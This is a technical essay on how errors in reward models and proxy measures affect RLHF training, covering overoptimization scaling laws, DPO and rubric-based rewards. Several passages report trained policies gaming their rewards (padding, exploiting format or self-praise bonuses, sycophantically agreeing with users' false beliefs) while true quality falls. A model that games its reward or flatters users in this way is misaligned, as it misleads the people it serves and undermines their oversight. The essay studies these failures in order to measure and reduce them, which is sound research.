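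Human review corrected little of the original bias. Doctors could decide whom to enroll, and 19.2% of the patients in the program were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference between the two figures is well within chance. If the doctors had chosen the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions at each score, the share would have been 26.9%.

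### Goals that the measure omits

Cost was a distorted measure of need, but even an accurate measure can leave out something else that matters. Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues studied this problem in their 2018 article *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Judges who set bail in New York are supposed to consider whether the defendant will return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this, and estimated that using its predictions to decide whom to release could reduce missed court dates by about a quarter without jailing more people.

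Judges may also care about violent crime, racial disparities or whether a defendant would lose a job. An algorithm could predict missed court dates better than judges do and still make worse decisions by the judges' own standards. The researchers call this omitted-payoff bias. In Baker's terms, f has a component that g lacks.

They tested for this problem by measuring some other outcomes. In their simulations, the algorithm's decisions also reduced violent crime, and a version of the algorithm could achieve most of its gains while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants. These results make the problem less worrying in this case. But the test works only for recorded outcomes, and predicting missed court dates more accurately can't replace it.

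### When is a proxy safe to optimize?

In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang show how to estimate the effects of programs whose results take years to appear. They use historical data to predict the long-term outcome from several short-term outcomes, called surrogates. This prediction is the surrogate index. They then compare the average index of people who received the program in an experiment with that of people who didn't. In a California job-training experiment, the method could have estimated the effect on employment over nine years from the first year and a half of data.

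The method needs a valid experiment, and the link between the short-term surrogates and the long-term outcome must be the same in the historical data as in the experiment. It also needs the surrogacy assumption, meaning that among people with the same surrogate values, those who received the program and those who didn't must have the same long-term outcome on average. The program may therefore affect the long-term outcome only through the surrogates, and the same surrogate values must predict the same average long-term outcome regardless of what produced them.

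A surrogate that works for one program can fail for another. Early employment may predict lasting employment for people who learned a trade. If a different program paid employers to keep people for eighteen months, early employment would rise just as much, but many of the jobs might disappear when the payments stopped. The index would then be wrong about the second program even if the historical data had no errors.

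A reward model resembles a surrogate index, because developers fit it to old answers and use it to judge new ones. In the padding example with b = 1, a reference-policy answer that scores one point higher than another is on average half a point better. Suppose a policy change adds one unit of padding to every answer. The score rises by one point and the old relationship predicts a quality gain of 0.5, but quality doesn't change. If the change had instead raised quality by one unit, the prediction would still be 0.5, but the actual gain would be one. The score is safe to optimize only if the changes that raise it also raise the true reward, and data from the reference policy alone can't establish that.

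### When the decision changes the error

A decision can also change how accurately people measure the outcome afterward. In the care program, Guerdan and colleagues found different error rates for enrolled and unenrolled patients. Doctors did not enroll patients at random, though, so part of the difference may reflect whom they chose.

Guerdan and colleagues tested models that account for only part of this problem. In a simulation with 60,000 cases, models predicted who would have a bad outcome without treatment. In one version, the recorded outcome missed 40% of the true bad outcomes among untreated people and included no false alarms. A model that ignored both the treatment and the recording errors was 54% accurate. With perfect outcome data, a model that still ignored treatment reached only 62%. A model that accounted for treatment but not recording errors reached 51%, no better than the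 model that ignored both. Correcting for both gave 74%, close to the 77% of a model trained on what would truly have happened without treatment. The models that left a problem uncorrected stopped improving at about 50,000 cases, so more data would not have helped them.

The pattern of the errors also mattered. When the records contained 20% false alarms and 20% missed cases, the model trained on them without correction was 75% accurate, slightly more accurate than the fully corrected model. Equal error rates don't change which outcome is more likely for a given person, so they do little harm to yes-or-no predictions.

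The full correction did so well partly because the researchers gave it the true error rates. When they estimated the rates from the data instead, its accuracy in the first version fell from 74% to 69%. The estimates also required outside knowledge, such as the true rate of the outcome or a group of people who were certain to have it. In tests with data from real health and employment experiments, no such group existed, and the corrections that assumed one performed poorly.

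In the hospital data, only 452 of 48,784 records came from enrolled patients, so their different error rates barely affected the overall figures. But reward training can change the whole distribution of answers, and error rates measured on the old answers may then apply to very few of the new ones.

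## How does a leftover error in the reward reach the trained policy?

The policy's answers change more as the optimization strength λ rises, so an error in the reward acts on answers that earlier optimization has already shaped. We can follow this process by raising λ in small steps.

### Which answers gain probability

For a given prompt, the best policy at strength λ is π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λ r̂(y)) / Z. A small rise in λ increases the weight of high-scoring answers the most, and Z then rescales everything so that the probabilities still add up to one. The net effect is that an answer gains probability if its score is above the policy's current average and loses probability if its score is below it:

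dπ(y)/dλ = π(y) · (r̂(y) − average r̂).

Now take any property g of an answer, such as its length. Multiplying both sides by g(y) and adding up over all answers gives

d(average g)/dλ = Cov(g, r̂).

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this identity for any bounded property. The covariance is over the answers that the policy gives at the current λ, so it generally differs from the covariance in the audit data or under the reference policy.

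If g is the measured reward itself, the rate is Var(r̂), which is never negative. (A statistics paper, *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014), uses this special case to find how fast an expected loss grows under the same kind of reweighting.) The measured reward therefore always rises with λ, whatever errors it contains. If g is the true reward, the rate is

d(average R)/dλ = Cov(R, r̂) = Var(R) + Cov(R, e).

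The first term is how fast the true reward would rise if r̂ had no error on these answers. The second is the effect of the error. It depends only on whether the errors rise or fall with the true reward, not on how large they are on average.

Training lowers the true reward when Cov(R, e) is below −Var(R). This means that, among the policy's current answers, the error falls by more than one point on average for each extra point of true reward. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) states that over any range of λ where Cov(R, r̂) is zero or negative and Var(r̂) is positive, the measured reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls.

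Milder negative covariance only slows progress. If a reward model shrinks every gap in true reward by 15%, like the survey respondents who moved their reported pay 15% closer to the average, then Cov(R, e) is −0.15 · Var(R), and training increases true reward at 85% of the full rate. A developer can make up the difference by raising λ.

### A test on agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues used the identity to study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the user, and let p be the share of the reference policy's answers that agree. At the start of training, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap between the average scores of agreeing and correcting answers. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers score higher on average, and less common if they score lower. If the reference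 policy almost never agrees, agreement increases slowly at first, even when the gap is large.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreement, using factual prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then ran best-of-n sampling with a different language model from the one that had generated these responses. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

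This supports the identity's prediction about direction, but not about size. The average gap predicts the direction only when optimization is weak. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which correcting answers score higher on average, but a few agreeing answers score so high that strong optimization still favors agreement.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that agreeing answers get an undeserved bonus of half a point and otherwise have the same distribution of scores as correcting ones. At an optimization strength of λ = 4, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(4 × 0.5), or 7.4, which takes a policy from 2% agreement to 13%. If a correction removes half the bonus, the odds grow only 2.7 times and agreement reaches 5%. Doubling λ to 8 brings agreement back to 13%, because the change in odds in this simplified case depends only on the product of λ and the remaining bonus.

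### Errors shared by every answer to a prompt

We calculate the covariance in the identity over the answers to each prompt, then average across prompts. An error that is the same for every answer to a prompt has zero covariance with anything, so it doesn't affect training.

A test that pools answers to different prompts can therefore make a reward model look better or worse for training than it is. Suppose both the true and the measured reward are higher for answers to easy prompts, and this shared difference between prompts has a variance of 4. Within each prompt, let the two rewards vary independently between answers, each with a variance of 1. The pooled correlation is then 4/5, or 0.8, but training on the measured reward gains nothing because it contains no information about which answer to a given prompt is better. Conversely, a reward model that ranks answers to the same prompt perfectly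 can have a low pooled correlation if it scores all the answers to some prompts too high.

A penalty on length or padding has a different effect from a reward shift that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Lamparth and colleagues point out that removing a single bias changes the reward differences between answers to the same prompt, so it changes the best policy.

A reward error that is the same for every response to a prompt is harmless only if the policy has no influence on which prompts it receives. Single-turn training meets this condition because its prompts come from a fixed set. In a longer conversation, the assistant's first answer affects what the user writes next. If the reward model overrates every answer that follows a compliment from the user, training will favor first answers that draw compliments.

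### The same error in a training step

Reinforcement learning approaches the best policy through many small changes to a neural network's parameters. Each change follows the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the average measured reward rises fastest. Since r̂ = R + e, and an average of a sum is the sum of the averages,

gradient of average r̂ = gradient of average R + gradient of average e.

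The training algorithm has access only to the sum of the two terms. The second term is large when a change in the policy's parameters would quickly raise the average error, even if that error is currently zero. The term is zero when no change in the parameters would affect the average error, even if that error is large.

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for policies that learn from simulated experience scored by a learned reward model. The algorithm estimates the gradient from a sample of attempts at the task. The expected squared distance between this estimate and the true gradient has two parts. One is sampling variance, which is inversely proportional to the number of attempts. The other is the squared length of the error's gradient, which more attempts do not reduce.

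Noise that changes with every scoring is less harmful. Timor and colleagues showed that if each score contains a fresh random error with a mean of zero, the estimated gradient is still correct on average and only its variance grows. A developer with a fixed budget can then choose between cleaner scores and more attempts. According to the paper's bound on the extra variance, the two options do equally well if doubling the spending on each attempt's scores halves the variance of the noise. If the noise variance falls by less than half, cheaper scores and more attempts do better.

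### What noise costs at a given distance

A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time. If an answer's score is 0.3 too high by chance, it stays 0.3 too high throughout training, and training makes the policy more likely to give that answer.

If such errors are independent of the true reward R under the reference policy, then at a given λ the policy gets exactly the same true reward as it would with a perfect reward model. This is because the weight exp(λ r̂) splits into exp(λR) · exp(λe), and the second factor doesn't affect how R is distributed. The errors do increase the KL divergence, because training also moves probability between equally good answers according to their errors.

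To calculate the cost, we need to know how fast K grows. For the best policy, K equals λ times the average measured reward, minus log Z. The slope of log Z is the average measured reward, which cancels against part of the first term, leaving

dK/dλ = λ · Var(r̂).

When λ is small, the variance has hardly changed from its value under the reference policy, so K ≈ ½λ² · Var(r̂), and the gain in true reward is about λ · Cov(R, r̂). Solving the first expression for λ and substituting it in the second gives

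true gain ≈ √(2K) · SD(R) · correlation of R with r̂,

where SD is the standard deviation. With a correlation of one, this is the most that any policy can gain at such a small distance. The econometrics paper *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) derives the same limit for a different purpose, to find how far an estimate can move when the model behind it is slightly wrong. For larger distances, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives upper bounds that also grow with √K, and finds that the gain in true reward shrinks when the reward model overestimates it.

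With classical noise, the correlation between the true and the measured reward is the square root of the reliability. At a reliability of 0.64, the policy gets 80% of the gain that a perfect reward model would give at the same KL divergence. Halving the noise variance raises the reliability to 0.78 and the gain to about 88%, and halving it again raises the gain to about 94%. The same relationship held for the city that chose among ten job-training programs, whose estimates had a reliability of 36% and which got 60% of the possible gain. A policy can also recover the loss by moving further, but at a reliability of 0.64 this takes 1.56 times the KL divergence.

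These percentages depend only on the correlation, so they also apply to errors that aren't classical. Suppose a reward model gives the best possible guess of the true reward from limited information, and its guesses explain 64% of the variance in the true reward. The correlation is again 0.8, so the policy still gets 80% of the gain at a given K. But the guesses vary less than the true reward, so at a given small λ the policy gets only 64% of the full gain, whereas with classical noise it would get 100%. Comparing two reward models at the same KL penalty coefficient can therefore give a different result from comparing them at the same KL divergence.

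Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, use this kind of best guess to steer a generative model. They combine several scores that are easy to obtain into a prediction of one that is harder to obtain. They prove that if the easy scores explain any of the variance, weak optimization against a good enough combination of them raises the true reward.

Baker's formula for employees has a close counterpart here. If each nat of distance does harm worth k points of true reward, for example by making the writing less natural, then the gain minus this harm at the best λ is about Var(R) · correlation² / (2k). The squared correlation replaces Baker's cos² θ. At a reliability of 0.64, noise reduces this net gain by 36%, and the best λ is 64% of the best λ for a perfect reward model.

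### How far half a correction goes

Noise on its own makes progress more expensive but doesn't reverse it. A systematic error can, as the assistant that pads its answers shows once padding has a cost. Quality q and padding p again follow independent bell curves with mean zero and standard deviation one under the reference policy. Now let

R = q − 0.1p²,  r̂ = q + (1 − c)·p.

Readers hardly notice a little more or less padding than usual, but they dislike a lot of it. The reward model doesn't penalize padding. Before any correction, it adds a bonus of one point per unit of padding.

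Multiplying a bell curve with a standard deviation of one by exp(λq) moves its center up by λ and leaves its width unchanged. Training therefore raises average quality by λ and average padding by (1 − c)λ. The average of p² rises by (1 − c)²λ², so

true gain = λ − 0.1(1 − c)²λ².

The benefit grows in proportion to λ, but the damage grows in proportion to λ². With no correction, the net gain peaks at 2.5 points when λ = 5 and returns to zero at λ = 10. With half the bias removed, it peaks at 10 points when λ = 20 and returns to zero at λ = 40.

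| λ | True gain, c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.5 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 20 | −20 | 10 | 18.4 | 20 |
| 40 | −120 | 0 | 33.6 | 40 |

At any λ, halving the bias cuts the damage to a quarter. But if any bias remains, the policy becomes worse than it was before training once λ passes some threshold. With 80% of the bias removed, that threshold is λ = 250. If a developer halves the bias and then doubles λ, the damage returns to its original level, though the benefit doubles.

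With no correction, the measured reward rises by two points for each unit of λ, even after the true reward starts to fall at λ = 5, so tracking the measured reward alone would not reveal the decline. By λ = 10, the measured reward has risen 20 points, while the true reward has no net gain.

An audit of the reference policy's answers wouldn't reveal the problem either, even if the auditors knew the true reward of every answer. With c = 0, Var(R) starts at 1.02 and Cov(R, e) at −0.02, so the error seems almost unrelated to the true reward. By λ = 5, the average answer has five units of padding, and further padding lowers the true reward noticeably and raises the error. The covariance has therefore fallen to −2.02, which exactly cancels Var(R), now 2.02. By λ = 10, the covariance is −6.02 and Var(R) is 5.02, so the true reward falls by one point for each unit of λ.

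The comparison changes a little at a fixed KL divergence. The divergence is K = ½λ²(1 + (1 − c)²), so a policy that moves less toward padding reaches a higher λ for the same K. At 25 nats, the true gain is 2.5 with no correction, 5.3 with half the bias removed and 7.1 with all of it removed. With d = √K, the uncorrected gain is d − 0.1d². Researchers have also fitted this form to experimental results.

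### Why a small leftover can do so little harm

The quarter rule comes from the same covariance. If b = 1 − c is the leftover bonus per unit of padding, increasing b slightly at a fixed λ changes the average true reward at the rate λ · Cov(R, p). When b = 0, training gives no extra reward for padding, so average padding stays at the level where slightly more or less makes no difference to readers, and the covariance is zero. As b increases, the covariance becomes negative in proportion to b, so the total damage grows with b².

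Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, use a general form of this argument. They start from the policy that the true reward would produce and add the reward model's error gradually, so that the reward is R + t·e with t running from 0 to 1. The true reward lost along the way is

loss = −λ · (average of Cov(R, e) as t goes from 0 to 1).

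If a correction removes the same share c of every error, a fraction t = 1 − c remains. A small leftover error is nearly harmless if e is unrelated to R among the answers that the true reward would select. If e falls as R rises among those answers, the damage from a small leftover error is proportional to its size, so halving the error only about halves the damage.

Sargood and colleagues show that, for small λ, the KL divergence between the trained policy and the one that the true reward would produce is about ½λ² · Var(e), where e is the leftover error. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) gives an exact formula in terms of the error's variance along the same kind of path. Halving every error therefore cuts the divergence to about a quarter. But a small divergence doesn't guarantee a small loss, because the policy may have changed in a way that matters a great deal to readers.

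### What the padding example assumes

The example's result depends on each of its three assumptions: Gaussian outputs, a bias that is linear in padding, and a quadratic cost that the reward model leaves out.

A leftover bias can outweigh the gain in quality at high λ because the reward model leaves out the harm padding does to readers. If it also subtracted 0.1p², more padding would eventually stop raising the measured reward. With no correction, average padding would level off at five units and lower the true reward by at most 2.5 points, while quality kept rising. The result also depends on how the loss grows with padding. If readers lost a fixed 1.5 points for each unit, the true gain would be λ · (1 − 1.5(1 − c)), which has no peak. Training would do harm from the start if c were below one third and help at every λ if c were above it, and halving the bias would halve the damage from padding.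 A similar linear term appears if the reference policy already pads its answers more than readers like.

If the bias is linear, a correction that works on ordinary answers works equally well on heavily padded ones. But if the bonus grows faster for heavily padded answers, the true gain peaks earlier than the formula predicts.

The example also assumes that quality and padding are independent. If their correlation were 0.2, perhaps because careful answers tend to include more caveats, training would raise average padding by 0.2λ even with the whole padding bonus removed (c = 1), because the reward model would still not penalize it. The true gain would peak at λ = 125. Such correlations matter more when several features are biased.

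The Gaussian assumption overstates the benefit of training because it puts no upper limit on quality. Higuchi and colleagues study a true reward with an upper limit, and find that when λ is large, the variance of R among the policy's answers falls in proportion to 1/λ². Training does harm once Cov(R, e) is below −Var(R), so as Var(R) shrinks, a smaller negative covariance is enough to make training harmful. Noise also accounts for a larger share of the remaining differences in score. If training halves the standard deviation of R and the noise stays the same, a reliability of 0.64 falls to 0.31. Heavy-tailed errors, where a few answers have extremely inflated scores, are even worse.

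*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that if the measured reward also has an upper limit, the policy approaches the one with the highest possible average measured reward as λ grows without bound. That policy gives only the highest-scoring answers, so the outcome depends on how good those few answers are. A correction that leaves the same answers at the top has no effect in this limit, however much it reduces the average error elsewhere.

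## How do true results rise and fall as training against an imperfect reward model goes on?

In the padding example, the true gain rises and then falls as the distance from the reference policy grows. Checking whether real language models follow such a curve requires many measurements of the true reward, and paying people to make them all would be very expensive. To avoid this expense, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model in place of people in their 2022 paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

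### A large reward model in place of people

This gold reward model was the InstructGPT reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers set aside 10% for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller model, once with best-of-n and once with reinforcement learning. Since the gold model could score any answer, they could track the "true" reward throughout.

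The gold score rose and then fell, while the measured reward kept rising. This trend is smooth only in averages over many questions, and the gold score on individual questions is erratic. For example, one test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a reward model with 12 million parameters gave its highest score to "a sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the answer it scored highest was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

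The gold model rated the pothole above the sponge, so it clearly differs from human judgment. The experiment measures only the errors that the smaller reward models add. The labels had no noise or labeler bias, so these errors came from the reward models' limited size and data.

### The two curves

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the gold scores well:

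best-of-n: true gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true gain = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β (not the KL penalty coefficient) describes how strongly the curve bends downward. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still predicted the gold scores well when they tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

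Larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods, and the decline was smooth enough to predict. α also changed smoothly with size for best-of-n, but a single α fitted reward models of every size for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues connect α with noise and attribute β mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. In the padding example, halving the bias has a similar effect, raising α from 1 to 1.26 and cutting β from 0.1 to 0.04.

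Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The optimization method mattered a lot, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to make similar progress. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

For reward models with 12 million parameters, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but α and β followed less clean trends than they did for model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't.

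### What would a smaller β buy?

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles both the distance and the height of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and the gain there is β times d. Because β now sits inside an exponential, halving it has a much larger effect. The following examples all use α = 1:

| Curve | β | d at the peak | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | Gain at the peak |
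|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1/4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Best-of-n | 1/8 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1/3 | 7.4 | 55 | 2.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1/6 | 148 | 22,026 | 25 |

Even the best-of-n peak moves too far away to reach in practice. Reaching a distance of 4 nats takes about 150 draws per prompt, but 16 nats takes about 24 million.

The last row is absurd. For an answer of 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), 22,026 nats is about 73 nats per token, so the reference policy would typically have to give each token a probability of about 1 in 10³². The gain of 25 standard deviations in the gold score is no more believable.

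The reinforcement learning formula also fails at small distances. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, while by the calculation in the previous section, the gain at a small distance can't exceed about √2 · d standard deviations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula probably doesn't hold there, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated less well or needed an extra parameter.

One alternative was d(α − βd^γ), which is the best-of-n curve when γ = 1. On the reinforcement learning data, the best fits had small values of γ, for which the formula closely resembles the logarithmic one. Halving β multiplies the distance at which the true reward peaks by 2^(1/γ), which is 2 if γ = 1, 16 if γ = 0.25, and about 1,000 if γ = 0.1. The predicted benefit of a better reward model therefore depends heavily on the exact shape of the curve, which measurements over a limited range of distances can hardly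 determine.

Predictions are safer at distances researchers have measured, but the predicted improvements are smaller. If the policy stays at the old peak, halving β raises the gain by 50% on the best-of-n curve and doubles it in the reinforcement learning example. Most of the tenfold improvement in the table comes from assuming the policy can safely move 20 times as far.

### Training without a separate reward model

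Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct preference optimization (DPO) overoptimizes even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They trained on 92,000 comparisons and tried seven strengths of the KL penalty. As a substitute for the true reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to one written by a person.

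These win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference policy. Under weak penalties, most of the largest models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest models overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest hardly overoptimized under IPO.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, like the best-of-n formula, had about the same error. The data are therefore compatible with both kinds of curve in the table, although the curves predict very different results for a smaller β.

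Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the comparisons leaving much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons: A beats B in one, and B beats A in the other. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is smallest whenever the trained policy does too. The loss is equally small whether the trained policy gives each of them 50% or gives each almost nothing and puts nearly all the probability on the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

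They also tested a partial correction by adding a term that discourages length to the training objective of the model with 2.8 billion parameters. This changed the relationship between win rate and KL divergence but did not relieve overoptimization, and they suggest that the term "might even exacerbate it". Close to the reference policy, the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one, although it had higher win rates once they adjusted for length. They tested only one kind of correction on one size of model, and GPT-4 may favor longer summaries, which would make the correction look worse than it is. Still, the result is what one would expect if length was only one of several features that the policy could exploit.

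Accuracy also did not help predict which policies would be good. A policy trained by DPO implies a reward for every answer. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of this implied reward in ranking pairs of answers had no clear relationship to the policy's win rate.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found something similar in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, which used language models as judges. A policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, a judge chose between them, and DPO updated the policy. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on votes on human-written stories. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often than verdict-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge got the higher gold rating.

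Policies trained with verdict-only judges also declined less after their peak, losing 60 Elo points on average, compared with 130 for policies trained with reasoning judges. On the usual Elo scale, this means a policy at its peak would beat its own final version 59% of the time with verdict-only judges and 68% with reasoning judges. The comparison is weaker because the researchers trained the two kinds of judge by different methods and the gold model was itself a verdict-only judge. When they asked another large model to compare the best policies from two of the settings, it preferred the ones trained with verdict-only judges in only 42 of 80 cases. Policies with high gold ratings could also write repetitively. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with a verdict-only judge began with the same line.

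### How much does more preference data help?

Developers can reduce some of a reward model's error by collecting more comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues derived a law for how much this helps, which the OpenAI experiments had left unclear.

In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer collects M comparisons without knowing in advance which answers are good or which prompt will come up. Then no policy within a KL divergence of K can achieve more than

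true gain = σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. The K term is the √(2K) · SD(R) limit from the previous section, which holds at every distance when rewards follow a bell curve. The M term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the developer has learned nothing about the rest. About 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt. Even someone who knew their exact rewards could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of m draws from a bell curve lies at most about σ√(2 log m) above the average.

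A policy can come close to this limit. Comparing every pair among √(2M) answers takes about M comparisons and reveals their complete ranking. The policy can then choose the best of roughly p√(2M) relevant answers. Taking the square root of M only halves its logarithm, so for large M and K the achievable gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit. The result also holds for noisy labels if there are enough answers, because ranking each answer by the share of its comparisons it wins averages out the noise.

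The gain therefore grows like √(min{log M, K}), which increases very slowly with M. If p = 1 and K is not the constraint, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by about 10%. Doubling the limit requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with log(pM), since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization. Developers can't yet use this rule to choose a specific K, because p is a stylized measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts. For 100,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 11.5 nats if p = 1 and 6.9 if p = 0.01.

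To test the law, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot arena and paired them up to make 300,000 comparisons. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons from two prompts, and larger sets added more prompts with 300 comparisons each. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

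With the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. For the larger reward models, the line in √(log M) explained 98.9% and 97.2%. The √(log M) fit also held when the researchers reweighted the sampled answers by the exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, and when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels. The gold scores for individual prompts didn't follow exact bell curves, so the law seems to work even when its assumptions aren't met exactly.

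The data are weaker evidence on whether the square root belongs in the formula. A line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest reward model and fitted slightly better than √(log M) with noisy labels, but √(log M) fitted significantly better for the larger reward models with exact labels. The two formulas are hard to tell apart between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When matched at both ends of that range, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. Under both, a further thousandfold increase in data would add about as much as the first 500-fold increase did, somewhat less under √(log M) and slightly more under log M.

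The theorem describes how high the true reward can get but doesn't explain why it later falls. Its proof uses a reward model that gives the best possible guess of each answer's reward. With such a model, allowing a larger K can never lower the expected true reward, so the curve flattens out. The true reward falls only if the reward model scores the answers that training selects higher than the data justify.

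The law also assumes that the labels reflect the true reward, apart from random noise. If labelers overrate long answers, collecting more labels would not reduce that bias. A developer who followed the recommendation would still let the policy move further as the dataset grew, and the bias would do more harm at the greater distance. The experiment can't show how serious this is, because it involved no human labels and no policy training.

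### Rewards from a list of criteria

Developers increasingly score open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A language model judge checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. The reward can be wrong if the judge makes mistakes or the list is incomplete.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall when training an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions using a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much graded the model's answers on a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. A constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the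 other rises, because it would shift all of that judge's scores by the same amount.

Yang and colleagues also tried leaving out a random subset of each rubric's criteria at every training step. Leaving out about half of them reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4, but raised the peak by only about two points.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately added a bias of known size to the reward. An answer earned a fixed bonus for a particular feature, such as certain words, a certain format or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, and in those the reward without the bonus stalled or fell. In the other two, the policy never learned to exploit the bonus during training.

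The exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, depending on the run. It began earlier when the feature was more common among successful answers than among unsuccessful ones in the first 60 steps. This is consistent with the covariance identity from the previous section, which implies that a feature spreads faster if it correlates with the true reward as well as with the bonus. With only six runs, the pattern is suggestive at best.

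Wang and colleagues then varied the bonus between 0.3 and 1. A larger bonus sped up learning before the exploitation took hold, but its size hardly mattered afterward. In one setting, the share of answers with the rewarded format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the bonus. The researchers conclude that the difficulty of producing the format limited the policy's progress. The training algorithm may also have contributed, because it compares several answers to the same prompt and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If the answers differ only in whether they earn the bonus, its size cancels out. A correction that shrinks a bias without removing it may therefore do little to slow its spread.

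Improving the judge is another partial correction. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak judge with a strong one, using a panel of three leading models as the reference. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 76 to 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%. At each checkpoint, they calculated how often all three panel models rejected the credit the policy had just begun to get on a criterion. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge but stayed between 15 and 21% with the strong one.

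On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

But the strong judge could correct only mistakes in applying the rubric. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on being correct or leaving something out. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one cut the decline in overall quality from 2.26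 points to 0.95, so the trained model was still worse than the original.

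## Does a smaller error mean a smaller loss, and which errors matter most?

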